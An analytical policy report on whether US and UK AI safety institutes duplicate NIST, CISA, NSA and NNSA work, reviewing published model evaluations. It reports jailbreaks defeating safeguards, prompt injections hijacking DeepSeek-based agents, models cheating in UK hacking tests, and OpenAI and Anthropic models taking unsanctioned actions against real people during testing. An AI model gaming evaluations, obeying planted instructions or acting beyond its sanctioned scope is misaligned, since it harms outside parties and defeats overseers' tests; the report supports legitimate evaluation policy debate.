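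In biology, the US institute found Sonnet well below the human experts on three of the five sections, about level with them on reading tables, and slightly ahead on DNA and protein sequences when it could use the analysis software. The o1 model appeared weaker than the experts on every section except tables. These scores may overstate a model's ability, because it can often rule out wrong answers without understanding the subject. When the institute checked this by turning 200 of the sequence questions into open-ended ones, most scores fell, although many of o1's wrong answers were off by only one.

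These scores only loosely indicate real danger. The questions covered ordinary research skills and left out knowledge of biological weapons. The testers wrote that trials with people in a laboratory would be better evidence of how much a model helps.

The safeguards results were clearer. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that both institutes found that known methods of tricking a model got past Sonnet's built-in protections in most cases. It adds that earlier research had found other companies' models similarly vulnerable. The tests did not cover measures outside the model that a company might use against misuse, so they show that one layer of protection was weak but do not establish the overall risk.

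Older government bodies helped with both tests. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, suggested and reworded items for a set of 115 requests for help with crimes. In the o1 test, specialists from the NSA and CISA read transcripts of the hacking attempts and gave opinions on how difficult and realistic the tasks were. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security assisted with biology. These agencies supplied knowledge to a test that the institutes ran, which counts against both a simple version of the duplication argument and the claim that the older agencies had nothing to offer.

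### Published tests since 2025

Several of the best-known later tests looked at models that people could already use. The table separates them from the tests of unreleased models.

| Model | Tester | When the test took place | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | US and UK | Before release | November 2024 |
| OpenAI o1 | US and UK | Before release | December 2024 |
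| Three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528, V3.1) | US | After release | September 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, early snapshot | UK | Before release | November 2025 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | US | After release | May 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | US and UK | After launch, before the planned release of its weights | July 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | UK | Not stated in the report's abstract | December 2026 |

Between 2025 and mid-2026, most of the US institute's published evaluations were of Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 sets of tests, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best. The institute also planted malicious instructions where agents built on the models would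 encounter them. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow them than agents using leading American models. When testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, that model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

This evaluation also measured how often models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, and Secretary Lutnick presented the results as proof that American AI "dominates". The security findings are useful to any company choosing a model. But the work served both safety and a policy of competing with China, and it did not require DeepSeek's permission, so it has little to do with the case for an institute that tests unreleased models.

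The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026 is a better example of what an independent tester adds. According to DeepSeek's own figures, the model matched American models that were about two months old. CAISI, as the US institute was then called, found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The institute had chosen its nine sets of tests in advance, so it could not select them to suit the result. Two of the sets were not public, which made it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers. The staff also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that their set-up was not holding the model back.

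To combine the tests into one scale, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The institute finds the values of ability (θ) and difficulty (δ) that best fit all the results, then converts ability into points, with every 200 points tripling the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are more than ten times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The method assumes that ability is a single quantity, which is a strong simplification because a model may be good at mathematics and poor at hacking.

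On 23 July 2026 the two institutes published another joint test, of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had launched the model on 16 July and planned to release its weights by 27 July. The weights were still private when the institutes published their results. The timing matters because once people have downloaded the weights, a company can no longer withdraw the model by taking it off its own website.

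*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed on average 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack that Mythos had finished, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi did not achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of 41 tasks based on flaws in the Chrome browser, while the best models did so on about 20. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The institutes called the findings preliminary, partly because Kimi's overall hacking score came from those 41 tasks alone.

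By then the 32-step network was becoming less useful as a test. Mythos had been the first model to complete it and GPT-5.5 the second, both in spring 2026, and by July four publicly released closed models had done so. The UK institute had therefore built a harder test.

The new network, Zero Energy, imitates the computer systems of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that experts spent five months building it with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, without deliberately leaving a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

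The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stresses that the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what the public could do with either model. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Even so, the test was far more demanding than the puzzles of 2024, and the result is an advance in what models can do without human help.

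Testing also provides an outside check on a developer's own risk rating. OpenAI calls a model's hacking ability "Critical" if, for example, the model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from only a broad instruction. While Astra was still unreleased, the company wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. Zero Energy was a well-protected target, although no one was defending it, and the outcome makes OpenAI's caution look justified. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the NCSC responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience.

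Stronger models also make testing harder. In July 2026 the UK institute reported finding models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, and cheating can inflate scores. In separate work, the institute found that raising the limit on a model's computing changed its measured ability, so a tester with limited computing may underestimate the model.

The tests can also do harm. In August the institute disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during its hacking tests, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). The institute changed its procedures, and in October it described new security measures and the work that remained. An agency taking over this testing would need an environment that a capable model cannot escape, which even an experienced institute had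 failed to provide. Critics can fairly ask whether a security agency would have been more careful, but the incident suggests that creating a second testing team would be slow and risky.

### What developers said they fixed

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described flaws they had fixed after testing by the two institutes. OpenAI wrote that it had fixed security flaws that the US institute found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. Anthropic wrote that it had strengthened Claude's safeguards after government testers found ways around them. On 13 September, the UK institute published a post about this voluntary work with both companies.

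These accounts are the best public evidence that the testing was useful. Two companies changed their products because government staff told them about flaws that the companies' own checks had missed. The 2024 reports show only that the institutes gave developers their findings before release, and a developer can ignore a finding.

The evidence is limited because the developers chose what to disclose. Both had reason to appear careful and cooperative, and they didn't have to list the problems they left unfixed. Outsiders therefore can't tell what share of the institutes' findings led to a fix, or how serious the unfixed problems were.

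The accounts also do not show that only an institute could have found these flaws. ChatGPT Agent's flaws involved ordinary computer security, and a good team at the NSA or a private security firm might have found them if OpenAI had given it access. Getting past a chatbot's safeguards takes more specialised skill, but private researchers have it too. In that case, the critic would have to argue that government testing repeats what companies can already buy, rather than that another agency was doing the work.

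The longer record on safeguards is consistent with the institutes having helped. In May 2024 the AI Security Institute found that basic tricks defeated the safeguards of leading public models. By December 2025 it judged that safeguards were improving, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. But two months later its researchers described an automated method for getting past the best-defended systems. Developers also had their own commercial and legal reasons to improve safeguards over that period, and nobody knows how much of the improvement came from government testing.

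### Five parts of the testing that an agency could do separately

The testing has five parts. An existing agency could match one part without matching the rest, so anyone who claims duplication has to say which part is duplicated.

1. Early access. The tester examines a model while the developer can still change it. This takes the developer's consent and a team that can finish within a short period.

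2. Tests across several dangerous capabilities. One team examines the same model for hacking, biology and AI development. Older agencies usually specialise in one of these fields, and nuclear testing, for example, draws on knowledge that few civilian staff have. A specialist may well produce the better test in its own field. The case for covering several fields together is that abilities spread. The UK institute found that hacking skill increasingly arrives as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported. An agency that watches only for models built to hack could miss it.

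3. Tests of safeguards. Here the tester measures how hard it is to get harmful help out of a model, which is a separate matter from what the model could do with its protections removed. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four British experts asking a chatbot for help with a biological weapon and turning to a custom algorithm when it refused. The work calls for persistence and knowledge of how models respond to manipulation, as well as enough biology to recognise a dangerous answer. A body can test capabilities without doing this, as the institutes did with o1.

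4. Comparison across developers. The tester runs the same tests on rival companies' models. A developer can do this with its competitors' released models, but it will rarely get their unreleased ones, and customers have reason to doubt its verdict. A university or another agency could compare models with public weights. The results depend heavily on the tests chosen. The UK institute put DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese model four to seven months behind the leading closed models on hacking, while CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind across five fields.

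5. Public findings. The tester publishes enough for companies, researchers and voters to use the results and criticise the methods. Publishing can conflict with early access, because developers may share less if they expect bad news to become public, and details of a successful attack can help criminals. The UK institute's silence on biology in 2024 shows that even a civilian body holds some results back. An intelligence agency could do the other four parts well and still publish almost nothing.

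## NIST's earlier AI risk work and the US institute

NIST has the best claim of any older agency to have covered this field already. It published a general guide to managing AI risks in January 2023, about nine months before the Commerce Department founded the US institute. By then, NIST's Information Technology Laboratory had been testing algorithms for decades. The institute's written guidance overlaps a good deal with this work, but its tests of unreleased models overlap much less.

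### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST wrote the guide, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI. Congress had called for it in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. Nobody has to follow it, and it applies to every industry, so a bank that screens loan applications and a hospital that buys diagnostic software can both use it. NIST divides the work of managing risk into four functions:

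- Govern: the organisation decides who is responsible for AI risks, writes policies and trains its staff. This supports the other three functions.
- Map: for each AI system, staff set out its purpose, its users, the people it could harm and the laws that apply. They then make a first decision about whether to go ahead.
- Measure: staff test the system before it goes into use and regularly afterwards. They record the results, along with any risks they could not measure.
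- Manage: staff rank the risks and decide whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each one. They also plan for failures, including how to switch the system off.

Some of this advice is close to the institute's concerns. NIST recommends that independent assessors, or at least employees who did not build the system, take part in regular assessments. It also advises an organisation to stop developing or deploying a system that presents catastrophic risks until it can manage them. But the organisation decides whether a risk is catastrophic, because NIST deliberately did not set an acceptable level of risk. NIST also acknowledged that experts had not agreed on robust ways to measure AI risks. A developer could therefore follow the framework and still not know how to test whether its model could help someone make a weapon.

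NIST's first case study of the framework in use was of Workday, which sells personnel and finance software to more than 10,000 organisations. According to Workday's *Using the AI Risk Management Framework*, its privacy and data engineers first compared the framework's categories with the company's existing controls to find ones that needed work. Staff from several departments then wrote new AI guidelines and changed how the company rates a product's risk. Workday set up an advisory board of senior executives to settle hard cases, and gave the people who build AI and the people who oversee it separate reporting lines. It also wrote a questionnaire for judging AI tools it buys from other firms.

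Most of these steps fall under "govern" and changed the company's committees, documents and responsibilities. None required NIST to examine a model, and the case study carries a notice that NIST "does not validate or endorse" any organisation's use of the framework. According to Workday's blog (2025), Coalfire, a private cybersecurity firm, rather than NIST, evaluated the company's AI processes and confirmed its alignment with the framework.

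The framework is therefore good evidence that NIST was writing voluntary guidance on AI before the institute existed, but it is no evidence that NIST was testing frontier models.

### Two guides to the same dangers

Two documents that NIST published after the institute's founding allow a closer comparison. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to supplement the framework with a companion on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. The department also had to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating what AI can do, and write guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. The order could not assign any of these tasks to the institute, which did not exist yet. The laboratory later wrote the companion and started new evaluations, and the institute drafted guidelines for developers.

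The companion is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually called the Generative AI Profile. It describes 12 risks, including false statements, leaks of personal data, biased output, easier hacking, and easier access to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Profile drew on the work of a public working group that had pre-deployment testing as one of its four main subjects.

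But the Profile gives advice about testing and reports no tests of its own. NIST relied on outside studies for evidence on biological weapons, and those studies had found that the language models of the time gave little more help than a search engine. NIST also limited the Profile to risks that already had evidence behind them, leaving out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. The institute's testers, by contrast, examine each new model for abilities that earlier models lacked.

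*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST, 2025) is the institute's own guide. A dual-use foundation model is a large general-purpose model that could also do serious harm, for instance by helping an amateur make a biological weapon. NIST released the first draft of the guide in July 2024, along with the final Profile. The law firm Greenberg Traurig counted four NIST documents on AI released on 26 July, three final and one draft.

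The misuse guide is narrower than the Profile. It leaves out accidents and covers only deliberate harm, such as building weapons, hacking, and making sexual images of children or of adults who have not consented. Its main readers are the companies that first develop these models. The institute set them seven objectives:

1. Identify how people might misuse the model.
2. Plan how to manage the risk.
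3. Protect the model from unauthorised access, where necessary.
4. Measure the risk of releasing it.
5. Reduce the risk before release.
6. Watch for misuse and respond to it.
7. Disclose how the company manages the risk.

The guide asks developers to judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the additional danger it introduces. If a criminal can already do the same harm as easily with existing tools, the model adds little risk. More than 70 experts commented on the first draft, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The institute responded by adding an appendix on measurement methods and two long ones, one on chemical and biological misuse and the other on hacking.

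The guide may never be finished. Comments on the second draft closed in March 2025, and a later note in *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) described the project as still active in August 2025. But when NIST presented the institute's guidelines to an advisory committee in March 2026, its slides listed three newer documents in the same series and omitted this one.

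The Profile and the misuse guide share much of their subject matter, including weapons, hacking and sexual abuse images. Some of the same organisations commented on both. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) sent NIST comments in June 2024 that discussed the Profile's weapons category, and it commented on the misuse guide nine months later. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit in Oxford, also commented on both. Schuett, Williams and colleagues mention in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* that they had commented on the draft Profile earlier that year. At least one senior person was involved in both the Profile and the institute. Elham Tabassi, whom NIST credits as a contributor to the Profile, became the institute's chief technology officer in February 2024.

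The Profile and the misuse guide overlap by the Government Accountability Office's definitions, and for a few readers they come close to duplication. The misuse guide would hardly help a hospital worried that a chatbot will invent details in a patient's summary, which is one of the Profile's examples. But a company like OpenAI received voluntary advice from two parts of NIST about preventing the same misuse of the same models.

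For such a company, the misuse guide differs from the Profile mainly in depth. The Profile describes the weapons risk in about half a page and then lists suggested actions for all 12 risks, while the misuse guide has a 16-page appendix on chemical and biological misuse alone. The institute told developers to consider its guide together with the framework and the Profile, so it evidently intended the guide as a supplement. The laboratory could have published one too.

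### What the laboratory tested

NIST's Information Technology Laboratory has long tested other people's technology, in fields such as biometrics (recognising people by their physical features) and information retrieval. It sets a common task, supplies the data and scores the results. Developers submit their technology to learn how it compares with others', and can improve it and try again. NIST (2024) explained that it considers itself a neutral party in this work. It tests only the systems that their owners choose to submit.

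NIST gave that explanation in May 2024, when it answered questions about a new programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). The first ARIA evaluations were to cover large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, at the three levels of model testing, red-teaming and field testing. NIST wanted better ways to measure how a system affects users and society in real use, which laboratory tests can miss.

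ARIA began six months after the institute, so it is weak evidence that NIST was already doing the institute's work. NIST also planned for the two to fit together. ARIA would inform the institute's work, and the institute's consortium of outside organisations might later help run similar evaluations on a larger scale.

Neither the 2024 answers nor the March 2026 slides mention a developer submitting an unreleased frontier model to ARIA. Outsiders cannot rule out such a submission, because NIST let participants hide their names in the published results. Under its own rules, the laboratory could test only what developers chose to send it.

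The laboratory's newest programme, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), started in July 2026. According to NIST (2026), data providers contribute a dataset that nobody else can see and a useful task to perform on it, while model providers submit models for NIST to run on the hidden data. The secrecy keeps the answers out of the models' training data. NIST's *FAQs* lists three initial tests, on quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics data and events in video. AITE launched with results from a single model, but NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tasks and plans to publish a leaderboard that names each model.

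| Work | Date | Tests of real models | Unreleased frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's older evaluations | Decades before the institute | Yes, of algorithms that owners submitted | None reported |
| AI Risk Management Framework | January 2023 | No | No |
| ARIA | Announced May 2024 | Planned, with models that owners submit | None reported |
| Generative AI Profile | July 2024 | No | No |
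| Institute's misuse guide | Drafts of July 2024 and January 2025 | No | No |
| AITE | July 2026 | Yes, one model at launch | None reported |

Only the framework and the older evaluations predate the institute. They show that NIST already offered general guidance and had measurement expertise, but they don't show that it tested unreleased frontier models.

A critic could plausibly argue that the laboratory would have done the institute's research on how to measure AI anyway. It had the expertise, and the 2023 order required NIST to work on evaluating AI capabilities whether or not anyone founded an institute. The argument is less convincing for the institute's other testing, because the laboratory would have had to give up a rule it had followed for decades. The institute tested DeepSeek's models without waiting for the company to submit them, and it published unflattering results. McBride's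 fear for NIST's neutrality makes more sense given that rule.

AITE and the institute now overlap in that both run models on hidden data, but they mostly measure different things. AITE's tasks come from people who want to know how well AI performs on their data, while the institute looks for dangerous abilities and security flaws. The March slides show that the institute also runs automated tests of software engineering, mathematics and general reasoning. AITE could well duplicate those general tests if it grows as planned and attracts the leading developers. It would still be a poor substitute for the tests of hacking and biology, because AITE publishes its results and some findings about weapons are too dangerous to publish.

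### How NIST divides the work now

In the March 2026 slides, NIST presented the institute and the laboratory as separate programmes, each with its own representative. The institute's priorities are largely about national strategy: spreading American AI at home and abroad, keeping it secure, protecting it from adversaries and tracking competition with China. The laboratory's priorities include better ways to measure whether AI systems are trustworthy, resources for people deciding how to use AI, and American leadership in technical standards.

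The boundary is much less clear in the work itself. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the government to develop "the science of measuring and evaluating AI models". NIST's slides cite that instruction for both the institute's model evaluations and the laboratory's ARIA programme, so the two programmes share at least part of their mandate.

The institute and the laboratory both work on AI agents, though the institute has done most of the visible work. It built a copy of Google's office software, filled it with thousands of realistic files, and tested whether an attacker could hijack an agent working inside it. It also developed a system that automatically searches for stronger attacks, because ordinary security tests often make models look safer than they are. When it asked the public about securing agents, it received about 400 submissions. NIST's list of the institute's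 publications also includes an initiative to help agents act securely for their users and work with other systems. More than 1,000 people registered for the laboratory's webinar on building measurement into systems of agents.

The institute's guidance on testing is more specialised than the framework. Its draft on benchmarks advises evaluators on making their results valid and reproducible, though the laboratory could equally have written it. A second publication argues that evaluators should state the statistical model behind their analysis. A third covers monitoring AI systems after deployment. The framework had already advised organisations in 2023 to plan for such monitoring, but the institute's document goes further by collecting current practices and unsolved problems from workshops and published research.

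Federal procurement is a similar case. The institute's agreement with the General Services Administration, signed in March 2026, covers USAi, a platform where federal agencies can try out and adopt AI systems. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes plans for guidelines on "pre-deployment assessments". Here, agencies would assess a product before their own staff use it, perhaps long after its public release. They need to know whether it is secure and works well in their offices, and helping organisations make that kind of decision is one of the laboratory's stated aims.

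The laboratory's stated remit has become broader. NIST's *SI Research, Measurement, and Standards Division* describes a division that leads the laboratory's AI programme and works on measurement, testing, guidance and standards, which are also four of the institute's main activities. Outsiders might reasonably see only one programme, since a NIST web page on AI testing lists the launch of AITE next to the institute's assessment of Kimi K3.

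### Could the guidance have stayed in the laboratory?

Critics' claim of duplication is strongest for voluntary guidance and standards. The laboratory had written the leading American guide to AI risk before the institute existed. The 2023 order assigned the red-teaming guidelines to the Commerce Department, which could have passed them to the laboratory. The laboratory also covered weapons and hacking in the Profile. An existing body therefore had the mandate, most of the expertise and a track record, and the work did not require access to unreleased models.

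The institute's defenders can answer that people who test frontier models write better guidance about testing them, because someone who has watched an agent cheat on a benchmark can warn other evaluators about it. The argument is strongest for the institute's November 2026 draft on uplift, the extra help a person gets from a model. The Profile had relied on outside studies for evidence on uplift. The argument is weaker for procurement and general advice on monitoring, where experience with unreleased models matters less. Even for uplift, the testers could have passed on what they learned to colleagues in the laboratory.

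A better reply is that the institute is part of NIST, whose director is also the institute's acting head. Giving the guidance back to the laboratory would mean moving a few people within one agency, and it could not save much because the institute's whole budget is so small. This part of the dispute is therefore largely about NIST's internal organisation and has little to do with whether the government should keep an AI safety institute.

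The overlap remains despite this reply, because GAO's definition covers programmes as well as agencies. Two programmes in one agency can still waste outsiders' time. The Johns Hopkins centre and the Oxford researchers each had to answer separate consultations on documents that covered some of the same dangers. A single guide with a detailed supplement for frontier developers would have spared them some of that work.

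NIST could make such a change without Congress, since no statute divides the work between the institute and the laboratory. Moving the testing of unreleased models to the laboratory would be harder, because the laboratory would have to choose which models to examine, keep many of its findings confidential and sometimes publish judgments on companies that hadn't requested them. It would probably need a separate team with separate rules, similar to the existing institute.

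## What cyber and national security agencies did before June 2026

Intelligence and security agencies routinely keep their findings secret, which NIST's laboratory isn't used to doing. The American agencies most likely to have already done the institute's work are CISA, the NSA (through the AI Security Center it opened in 2023), and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) in the Department of Energy.

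People describe much of these agencies' work as "AI security", a phrase that covers two different jobs. One is securing AI systems, for example by stopping a spy from stealing a model's weights or a hacker from corrupting the model that a power company uses to balance its grid. The other is measuring what a model could help an attacker do, such as discover unknown flaws in the power company's other software. An agency can protect AI systems very well without ever measuring a model's dangerous abilities, and only the measuring resembles the institutes' capability evaluations.

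The table applies the four tests to that measuring work.

| Test | CISA | NSA | NNSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Only on a broad reading | Explicit from October 2024 | Explicit for nuclear risks by October 2024 |
| Expertise | Network defence | Hacking and code-breaking; skill in model evaluation not public | Nuclear weapons; red-teaming of models from 2024 |
| Access | None to Mythos in April 2026 | Mythos by April 2026; earlier access not public | Claude models from April 2024 |
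| Record | Advice on the institutes' tests | Advice on the institutes' tests; any other tests secret | Tests since April 2024, findings secret |

### CISA

CISA (2023) published a roadmap for its AI work in November 2023, the month the institutes began. Most of the roadmap concerns securing AI systems. The agency planned to write guidance on red-teaming, add AI weaknesses to the national database of software vulnerabilities, and use a flaw in an AI system to test the existing process for privately reporting software flaws.

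The part of the roadmap on protecting critical infrastructure from malicious uses of AI comes closer to the institutes' work. CISA planned to assess such threats together with agencies and companies "that develop, test, and evaluate AI tools". It evidently expected its partners to do much of the testing. CISA itself planned to meet with industry, share threat information and publish advice, and it proposed to measure success by counting publications and meetings.

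A year later, two CISA officials, Spring and Bawa, explained in *AI Red Teaming* how the agency divided its testing. CISA would contribute to tests of unreleased models through TRAINS, the interagency taskforce that the US institute chairs. After deployment, it would do its own testing, including penetration tests, in which staff try to break into a system with its owner's permission. Organisations had already begun asking for such tests on large language models. A penetration test of a hospital's chatbot can show whether an intruder could use it to get into the hospital's systems, but not whether the underlying model could help the same intruder attack a different hospital.

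Spring and Bawa also make the best case from inside a cyber agency for relying on existing methods. They argue that AI testing is a branch of software testing, a field with more than forty years of experience, and that AI's supposedly special problems are old. In 1986, for example, a software flaw in the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine led to several deaths. The flaw was hard to reproduce, much like a chatbot's occasional bad answer, because it depended on the order in which operations happened to run. Organisations that recognised the similarity could avoid setting up "parallel testing processes" and save time and money.

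This argument is convincing for products that must work reliably and resist attack, but less so for dangerous capabilities, because a model that writes excellent attack code may have no fault. Someone testing car brake software checks whether it works as intended, while an institute's tester has to estimate how much a working model would help a criminal. Spring and Bawa accepted the institute's lead on pre-deployment testing, so they were not using their argument against the institute.

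By 2026 CISA had also lost more than a third of its workforce, and President Trump had proposed cutting its budget by up to $707 million, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic had briefed the agency on what Mythos could do, but CISA was not among the more than 40 companies and organisations that received the model to test it and strengthen their own defences.

### The NSA's AI Security Center

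The NSA's director, General Paul Nakasone, announced the AI Security Center in late September 2023, about five weeks before the institutes began. The centre was to become the focal point for "best practices, evaluation methodology and risk frameworks", according to *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* (Clark, 2023). A critic could fairly read "evaluation methodology" as a mandate to test models.

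However, the centre's stated purpose was to help national security agencies and defence contractors adopt AI securely. Nakasone defined AI security as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing", and also wanted to keep foreign spies from stealing American models. The centre has since changed its name. Its current page, NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, keeps his definition and adds that the work protects training data and models from attack, theft and damage. "Doing the wrong thing" could include helping a hacker, but the rest of the definition is about defending the AI system itself.

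The centre's public work is also defensive. In November 2023 the NSA, CISA, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and other partners issued guidelines to help developers build and run AI systems securely (NSA, 2023). The AI Security Center later published advice with CISA for organisations that deploy AI systems built by others.

The NSA may have been testing models' hacking abilities in secret. It had hackers who could judge the results and an obvious reason to want them. The best public clue is a memorandum President Biden signed in October 2024, which gave the agency 120 days to "develop the capability" for rapid, systematic, classified tests of those abilities. The wording suggests that the NSA did not yet have that capability. But the memorandum also told the Energy Department to "seek to develop" a similar capability for nuclear risks, when the department's NNSA had already been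 testing a model for six months. So the NSA could also have had an effort under way that was smaller or slower than the memorandum called for.

The public evidence of NSA access to a restricted frontier model dates from April 2026, when Axios reported that the agency was using Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had decided not to release to the public. This was awkward for the government because the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Using a model is different from evaluating it, and the NSA may have used Mythos as other organisations with access mostly did, to look for weaknesses in their own networks.

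No public evidence shows that the NSA, CISA or any other cyber agency had comparable access to unreleased models before the institutes began in November 2023. The NSA could have kept such access secret, but CISA is a civilian agency that published its plans, so the lack of evidence is a stronger sign that it had none.

### Nuclear testing with Anthropic

The National Nuclear Security Administration is the strongest evidence that the institutes were not alone in testing frontier models. Its specialists began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). That was four months before the US institute signed its first agreements with developers.

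The specialists tested whether people could use the model to help develop nuclear weapons. They worked in a top secret environment, and Anthropic says it was the first frontier developer to evaluate a model with the NNSA and the national laboratories in one. Anthropic prepared Claude for government use through its partnership with Amazon's cloud business. The pilot later moved to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025.

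A company could not easily have done this alone, because a tester without a security clearance may not recognise a dangerous answer. The NNSA already employed people who could recognise one, and the pilot shows that a specialist agency could get a frontier model directly from its developer. The NNSA passes all four tests within its own field.

The NNSA pilot is not evidence that the agency tested models before deployment, which the UK institute had begun doing by February 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already public when the NNSA tested it, and neither Axios nor Anthropic indicates that Claude 3 Sonnet was unreleased. The pilot involved only one developer, Anthropic, which did not disclose the findings but planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations. The work also began five months after the two institutes did, so it does not show that governments routinely tested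 frontier models before the institutes existed.

After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a level of secrecy that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it. As a safeguard, they used it to build a classifier, a program that automatically sorts conversations into the two kinds.

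The NNSA had to keep some information secret and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on hundreds of artificial prompts that Anthropic generated from the agency's examples. Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and raised no false alarms, and that 96.2% of its labels were correct overall.

The classifier missed 5.2% of the weapons prompts. If there were no false alarms, these misses were its only errors and made up 3.8% of all test prompts, so weapons prompts must have been about 73% of the test (3.8 ÷ 5.2). Weapons prompts are rare in real use, so a false-alarm rate too low to appear among the harmless test prompts could still produce many more false alarms than real detections across millions of ordinary conversations.

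Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic. The classifier flagged conversations about news from the Middle East, but a further review of several flagged conversations together showed that they were harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic planned to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

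No public account shows whether the partnership and its nuclear tests survived 2026. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, reported that President Trump had directed federal agencies to "immediately cease" working with Anthropic's technology. The NSA was using Mythos weeks later, so the order did not end all of the government's work with the company.

The US institute left nuclear testing to the Energy Department, so the nuclear work is weak evidence that the institute is redundant. But it shows that a government can test for one danger without an AI safety institute. A critic could reasonably ask why the government could not have tested for biological and hacking dangers in the same way.

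### Who got which job under Biden

Biden's executive order of October 2023 assigned AI work to agencies across the government. NIST says that, besides its work on guidelines and benchmarks, it had to work with the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation to ensure that testing environments were available. The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, had to apply safety standards to critical infrastructure and address the danger of people using AI to build weapons, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Cybersecurity Agency Outlines Approach to AI for Cyberdefense*.

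Biden's order also directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing the most powerful models, under the defence-production law that Thierer objected to. Until the department set its own definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to describe their training plans, their protections for model weights, and the results of their own red-team tests.

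This duty gave the government information about companies' models but no right to test them. If a company reported that its testers had failed to get help with a weapon from its model, officials still needed a voluntary agreement with the company to check the result.

A year later, Biden (2024), in *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, set out more clearly who should test what:

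- The US institute became the main government contact for developers on voluntary testing, before and after release. It led unclassified tests for hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and models acting on their own.
- The NSA was to build classified tests of whether models could speed up hacking operations.
- The Energy Department, mainly through the NNSA, led nuclear and radiological testing. It was to finish an initial evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model at the right level of secrecy, and to test some models after modifying them to perform better.
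- CISA was to keep applying the institute's guidance in its work on critical infrastructure. It received no model-testing task of its own.

Classified testing for chemical and biological weapons was less advanced, and in October 2024 it was still being planned. The White House gave the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the institute 210 days to write a plan for it, and gave the Energy Department 270 days to start a pilot project that could provide the facilities.

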